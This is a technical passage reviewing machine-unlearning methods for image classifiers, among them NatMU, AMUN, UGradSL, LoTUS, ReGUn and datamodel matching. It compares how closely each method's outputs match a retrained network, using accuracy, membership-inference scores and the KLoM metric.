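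Without a soft target, then, the engineer has to stop at the right moment, and that moment differs between photographs. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the *missing targets* problem. They followed individual CIFAR-10 photographs while SCRUB made a network forget them. For many photographs, the network's outputs came close to those of retrained models and then moved past them, but at different times, so no single stopping point suited them all. In a blog post about the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a sentence in *Harry Potter* about making telephone calls and shouting. The sentence could easily appear in another novel, so a model that had never read the book might still complete it, and unlearning the book should hardly raise a model's loss on that sentence.

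Using the soft target is circular, because the engineer has to retrain the model to find out what a retrained model would answer, and could then use the retrained model itself. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* makes the same point, and argues that earlier methods settled for incorrect labels because the ideal ones were unavailable. Several newer methods try to find a substitute for those ideal labels.

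### Mixing in part of another photograph

NatMU, the method in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, changes the image so that the new label is partly right. It blends each forgotten photograph with a retained one from another class:

x_mixed = m · x_forgotten + (1 − m) · x_retained

The number m varies from pixel to pixel between 0 and 1. One version keeps the forgotten photograph in the middle and fades into the retained one towards the left and right edges. Another does the reverse, and two more rotate these patterns by 90 degrees. The four retained photographs come from the wrong classes that the original network ranks highest for the forgotten photograph. A forgotten cat might therefore be blended with a dog and labelled "dog". The network can predict that label by relying on the dog, which it already recognises, and responding less to the cat.

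The engineer adds the blends to the retain set and trains for about five epochs. The table shows results, in percent, for deleting a random 1 percent of the training data. "Taken for training data" is the share of forgotten photographs that the simple, confidence-based membership attack classifies as training data.

| Data | Measure | Retraining | Random labelling | SalUn | NatMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
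| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on forgotten photographs | 92.8 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Taken for training data | 80.2 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 71.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on forgotten photographs | 75.3 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Taken for training data | 55.2 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Accuracy on forgotten photographs | 68.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Taken for training data | 49.1 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 36.8 |

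The accuracies agree because the researchers tuned every method to match retraining on that measure. The membership figures show differences that the matched accuracies hide. Random labelling left the network far less confident about the forgotten photographs than a retrained one would be. NatMU closed most of that gap, though 9 to 14 points remained.

NatMU also depends less on stopping training at the right point. When the researchers trained for 20 epochs instead of five, accuracy on the forgotten data fell well below the retrained model's level with the relabelling methods but stayed close to it with NatMU. For one group of vehicles, the paper reports that NatMU narrowed the gap from 39.4 points to 1.7.

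In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. They first kept the same four labels for each forgotten photograph but removed the retained image, leaving only the faded parts of the forgotten one. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs dropped significantly. They then put the labels on the whole forgotten photograph, and both accuracy and the membership figure became extremely low. This second version is a form of random labelling with four plausible wrong labels. The labels were the same each time, so the damage came from the images they were attached to.

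The researchers also checked whether the network had learned the false association itself, by showing it the faded parts alone and counting how often it gave the new label. A network trained without the retained image soon gave the new label, while one trained with it rarely did. This is good evidence that relabelling need not teach a network that a particular cat is a dog, but the test does not measure whether the network has lost its old memory of the cat.

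### Labels that the network already gives

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) aims to make the network as unsure of a forgotten cat image as a retrained network would be. It searches for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network change its answer. The search starts with a very small limit on the change and doubles it until the network makes a mistake.

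Boundary Unlearning uses an altered image of this kind only to choose a label, and then puts that label on the original photograph. AMUN leaves the label on the altered image, so the forgotten photograph never gets a false label. If the network calls the altered cat a dog, the engineer trains the network on the altered image as "dog" and, in the standard version, on the original photograph as "cat". The two images are almost identical, so the boundary between the classes has to pass between them, and the network becomes less certain about the original.

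In the CIFAR-10 test of unlearning a tenth of the data, AMUN had a membership score of 50.2 percent and random labelling had 51.3, where 50 is ideal. Averaged over this score and three accuracies, AMUN differed from retraining by 0.6 points, SalUn by 1.4 and random labelling by 1.7. AMUN's advantage was larger without the retain set, where its membership score was 52.2 percent, compared with 61.9 for random labelling. However, its test accuracy fell to 91.7 percent, compared with 94.3 after retraining.

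Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also trained a network on the altered images alone. Every label in that training set was false, yet the network kept most of its test accuracy. Accuracy fell much further when they put random wrong labels on the altered images, put AMUN's labels on the original photographs, or replaced the altered images with random ones at the same distance from the originals. A false label therefore does little general damage if the network already gives that label to the image. The experiment measured test accuracy, which reflects side effects but doesn't show whether the network forgot anything.

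They also prove a limit on how far the weights end up from the retrained ones after a single training step:

‖w_AMUN − w_retrained‖² ≤ ‖w_original − w_retrained‖² + (2/β) · (Lδ − C)

Here δ is the size of the change to the image, L measures how sensitive the model is to such changes, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can vary. C is larger when both the original and the retrained model misclassify the altered image. The bound guarantees progress only if C is greater than Lδ, which is why AMUN searches for the smallest change that works. But the proof assumes a convex loss, so it does not apply to ResNet-18.

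### Softer labels and softer outputs

*Label smoothing* usually takes a little probability away from the correct label and shares it among all the classes. The UGradSL method in *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines the reverse of this with gradient ascent. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, the true class has a weight of 1 − α(K − 1)/K and every other class has α/K. With ten classes and α = −0.2, these weights are 1.18 and −0.02.

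For the cat, plain gradient ascent begins with a push on "cat" of only 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. With the smoothed label, the first push is 0.99 − 1.18 = −0.19, the same as from the ideal soft target in the example, so the method fixes the slow start of gradient ascent. But it spreads the opposite push almost equally over the nine other classes, whereas the ideal target puts most of it on "dog". It also has no built-in stopping point. When the probability of "cat" has fallen to 80 percent, where the push from the ideal target would reach zero, the push from the smoothed label has doubled to −0.38.

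Di and colleagues want the model to make wrong predictions with equally low confidence. Methods that use an untrained teacher have roughly the same aim, as does DF-MCQ for language models. They explain their theorem about getting closer to retraining by assuming that exact unlearning would make the prediction wrong, which is reasonable when a whole class is deleted but usually false when the deleted data are scattered photographs. They also prove a form of label privacy, under which the network's answer should depend little on the true label. A retrained model that is 80 percent sure of "cat" would not satisfy this very well. They report 66 percent better "unlearning accuracy" than gradient ascent, but a higher score does not by itself mean a closer match to retraining.

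One part of UGradSL is meant to approximate the retrained model's behavior. The smoothing rate for each forgotten example depends on how many retained examples are near it, on the theory that a photograph similar to many retained ones needs less forgetting.

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, object that random labels increase uncertainty indiscriminately. Like Golatkar and colleagues, they want to remove only what is specific to the forgotten photographs, such as an unusual fur pattern, and to keep global information such as the shape of a cat's body. LoTUS trains the network towards softened versions of its own earlier outputs, with some random noise added, and sets the amount of softening by a simple rule:

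accuracy of the unlearned network on the forget set = accuracy of the original network on unseen data

Calculating the right-hand side doesn't require retraining. If the original network gets 93 percent of unseen photographs right, the unlearned one should get about 93 percent of the forgotten ones right.

Softening keeps the network's ranking of the classes, so "dog" remains the leading alternative to "cat". Dividing the scores in the example by two gives about 80 percent for "cat", 6 for "dog", 3 for "truck" and 12 for the other seven. The confidence in "cat" is right, but "dog" gets less than half of the 15 percent it should have. The rule also controls only an average. It cannot adjust for how difficult each photograph would be for a retrained model, so a typical cat and a very unusual one may both end up at 80 percent when they should be at, for example, 97 and 40.

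The rule assumes that the forgotten and unseen photographs are similar, although Spartalis and colleagues accept synthetic images as the unseen set. Deleting a class requires a modified rule, because no global information about the class should survive. They also tested LoTUS on ImageNet, where retraining was impractical, and proposed a score that needs no retrained model. Its correlation with the corresponding score that uses a retrained model averaged 0.92.

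### Unfamiliar, or just uncertain

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) state the principle behind these methods most directly in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. They argue that making a network "more wrong" about photographs makes it appear to have forgotten them, while unlearning should make it treat them like photographs it has never seen.

Their method, ReGUn, uses held-out photographs that were never in the training data. For each batch of photographs to be forgotten, it draws a held-out batch with the same number from each class as that batch, runs the original network on the held-out batch and averages the predicted probabilities. The network then trains towards this average on every photograph to be forgotten in the batch, and trains normally on retained photographs.

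A random batch from CIFAR-10 contains roughly equal numbers of all ten classes, so averaging over it gives a target of roughly 10 percent for each class. The target for a forgotten cat is then about 10 percent "cat", though the network would probably give an unseen cat far more. Mirlach and colleagues stress that they do not use a uniform target, but for batches like this their target is nearly uniform, and therefore close to the untrained teacher's. The correct labels on retained photographs presumably stop the network from reaching it.

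The table gives the average gap from retraining, in percentage points, over accuracy on retained, forgotten and test photographs and a membership score.

| Network and data | Share forgotten | ReGUn | AMUN | SalUn | Untrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1.2 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
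| Swin-T, TinyImageNet | 1% | 5.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Swin-T, TinyImageNet | 10% | 3.1 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Swin-T, TinyImageNet | 50% | 1.4 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

ReGUn has the smallest gap of these four methods in four of the six cases. SalUn, which uses random labels, does best in one. AMUN's lead over SalUn is less consistent here than in its own paper. Even a carefully designed target can overshoot. When only 1 percent of CIFAR-10 was to be forgotten, AMUN lowered accuracy on those photographs to 87.9 percent, compared with 94.2 after retraining, and its membership score fell to 44.2.

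Mirlach and colleagues also ran a test that seems to remove the circularity, using a retrained network instead of the original to calculate the targets. The results hardly changed. With a tenth of the data forgotten, the average gap was 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on TinyImageNet with either network. Their explanation is that averaging cancels most of the differences between the two networks, leaving at most 11.5 percent of their disagreement on single held-out photographs.

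But a batch average also loses the information that made the ideal target valuable, which is how much to change the output for each photograph. The two networks disagreed 1.3 to 4 times as much on forgotten photographs as on held-out ones, and this extra disagreement reflects what the original network had learned from the forgotten photographs. The test therefore shows that ReGUn doesn't need a retrained model, but it doesn't show that the retrained model's answers are unimportant. In class deletion, the averages stayed different and the retrained teacher did better.

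### Predicting what the retrained model would answer

Georgiev and colleagues first tested whether the ideal targets would work if they were available. They trained the original network to reproduce a retrained network's outputs on the forget set and a sample of retained photographs, a method they call *oracle matching*. This brought the network close to retrained ones, including on photographs outside the sample, with less than 5 percent of the computation needed for retraining. Retained photographs amounting to about 4 percent of the training data were enough.

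They then replaced the oracle with a prediction. A *datamodel* estimates a network's output on one photograph x from the list of photographs in the training set, by adding up a number βᵢ(x) for each of them. To find these numbers, the researchers train many networks on random parts of the data, record their outputs on x, and fit the sum to the results. To predict the output after retraining, they subtract the contributions of the forget set F:

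predicted output on x = current output on x − Σᵢ∈F βᵢ(x)

Suppose the output is the logarithm of the odds for "cat", so that a probability of 99 percent corresponds to 4.6. If the forgotten cat photograph contributes 2.5 to its own output and similar forgotten photographs contribute 0.7 in total (both figures are invented), the predicted output without them is 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4, or 80 percent. The photograph's own contribution corresponds to Feldman's memorisation score. Using it alone worked for random forget sets but not for sets of related photographs, because their contributions to one another matter.

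*Datamodel matching* trains the network towards these predictions, with this loss on each photograph:

‖current scores − predicted scores‖²

The work was later published as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*.

To measure the result, Georgiev and colleagues introduced *KLoM*, short for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is a measure of how strongly a network favours the correct class. They collect the margins for one photograph from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned networks and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If both are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and their averages are d apart, the score is:

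KLoM = d² / (2σ²)

If a frog photograph's margin averages 3 after retraining, with σ = 1, an unlearning method that leaves an average of 3.5 scores 0.125, while one that pushes it to −4 scores 24.5. The paper reports both the average and the 95th percentile of these scores for forgotten, retained and unseen photographs, so a few badly handled photographs count. Unlike a membership test, KLoM also gives a poor score to a network that guesses, because it compares the margins with those of working networks.

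On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, datamodel matching came closer to retraining by this measure than gradient ascent, SCRUB or further training on the retain set did. Some of those other methods did worse than leaving the network unchanged. Datamodel matching's largest remaining errors were on retained photographs, perhaps because the training undid some of the network's overfitting to them.

The method is still circular, because it requires retraining in advance. To test how much computation it needs on CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues fitted datamodels with between 1,000 and 40,000 trained networks. They leave this computation out of their comparisons because one set of datamodels can serve many requests, but a company with fewer than 1,000 deletion requests might do better to retrain for each one. TRAK, a faster way to estimate the contributions, needed a thousandth of the computation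 and still beat the earlier methods, though it scored worse than datamodels. Even the most efficient estimates take about as much computation as training the original model, and Georgiev and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding as it stands for language models or for classifiers with many classes.

### The right answers from an unchanged network

The datamodel prediction can also serve as an unlearning method on its own. An operator could keep the original weights, subtract the forget set's contributions from each output and show users the result. Georgiev and colleagues tested this and found that the outputs came close to those of retrained networks for almost all photographs. A good KLoM score is therefore possible even when the network's weights have not changed. They point out that privacy may still require deleting the original model.

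Datamodel matching does change the weights, and in a simple case, training on the forgotten data with the right targets removes its influence. For a linear model with more features than examples, Georgiev and colleagues prove that matching the retrained model's outputs on all the training examples, including the forgotten ones, leads to exactly the retrained weights. When they matched outputs on the retained examples alone, the model made almost no progress, because the necessary changes lay in directions that those examples do not affect.

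That assurance does not extend to deep networks. Trained on a soft target, as on a wrong label, the network may lose the details it had memorised about a cat it was meant to forget, or it may keep them and learn to answer "80 percent" when they appear. Feature contraction and the class-mean remedy act directly on the representation, but they are not designed to reproduce a retrained model's answers.

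The evidence for the methods with better targets comes almost entirely from outputs: accuracy, confidence, membership inference and KLoM. AMUN's theorem is about weights, but it covers only convex losses. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* includes maps of which pixels influence the answer. In one image blending a bird and a butterfly, the influence moved from the forgotten bird to the retained butterfly. This suggests the network changed internally, but a few maps cannot show how much information remains.

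Oracle matching would allow a cleaner test, because its targets are correct by construction. An engineer could use it to unlearn a whole class, then run a linear probe and a relearning test on the matched network and on retrained networks. If the class were still easier to recover from the matched network, the problem would be training on outputs itself, and better targets could not fix it.
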